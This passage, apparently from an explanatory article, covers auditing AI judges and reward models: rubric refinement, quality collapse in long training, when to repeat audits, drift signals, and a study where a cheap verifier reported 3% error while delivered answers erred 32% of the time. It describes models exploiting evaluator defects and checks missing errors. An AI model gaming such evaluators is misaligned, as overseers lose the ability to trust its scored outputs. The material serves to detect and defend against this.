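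The win rates may also overstate the improvement, since GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the results. The refined rubrics still helped on HealthBench's expert-written criteria, where the model scored 0.351 with the four diverse pairs, compared with 0.300 both with the initial rubrics and when trained to imitate strong answers. In longer training runs on health and finance, quality peaked early and then fell quickly with the initial rubrics. With the refined, diverse rubrics, it stayed high much longer but still declined late in training.

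### When to repeat the audit

Repairing the evaluator changes which candidates score highest, so the old audit no longer covers the candidates that selection picks. The labels remain valid, because an answer's quality doesn't depend on the evaluator. The developer can rescore the labelled pool and have experts label the answers that newly reached the top. As before, the final estimate needs fresh prompts.

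Training moves the selected region even if the evaluator and N stay the same. If the trained model's answers score like the original model's best-of-64 picks, best-of-64 from the trained model resembles best-of-4,096 from the original. A defect in the top 0.1% of the original model's scores would then go from 6% of its full effect before training to 98% afterwards.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same problem in statistical terms. When a reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, training finds the best fit to the answers in its training data. Once the language model writes different answers, that fit is no longer the best one. Even with unlimited data from the original model, training may not reach the best result.

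An AI judge's accuracy doesn't always deteriorate during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a judge's rewards against an answer key throughout 100 training steps. The average reward never exceeded the language model's true accuracy, staying 0.04 to 0.06 below it for the whole run. The test covered one small language model on questions with known answers, and longer training might have given a different result.

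A new or retrained model, a different kind of prompt, or a selection budget larger than the audited pool calls for a new audit before deployment. So does any change to the evaluator's instructions, criteria, thresholds or scaling. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats all of these settings as part of the reward function and recommends recording their versions.

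The survey recommends tracking several things between audits: the distribution of scores, the rejection rate, disagreement among evaluators, and answers with unusually high rewards but weak independent support. One simple check is to measure how often a new answer outscores every audited answer to the same prompt. With 100 audited answers per prompt, this should happen about 1% of the time if nothing has changed. A rate of 5% would mean the system is producing answers in a range the audit barely covered.

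These signals can show that the scores have moved, but not whether quality has fallen. Quality can fall while the evaluator's own figures still look good. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) studied systems in which a cheap verifier accepts a model's answers or sends the task to a more expensive model. The error rate measured through the verifier stayed at 3%, while the true error rate of the delivered answers reached 32%. The gap was larger when a more capable model wrote the answers. The paper also argues that training on the accepted answers would reinforce the errors that the verifier misses.

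A developer therefore needs a regular supply of independent labels for selected outputs, even when every automatic signal looks normal. If precision was 80% at the last audit, about 140 new labels give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. Detecting a fall to 75% with the same probability takes more than 500.
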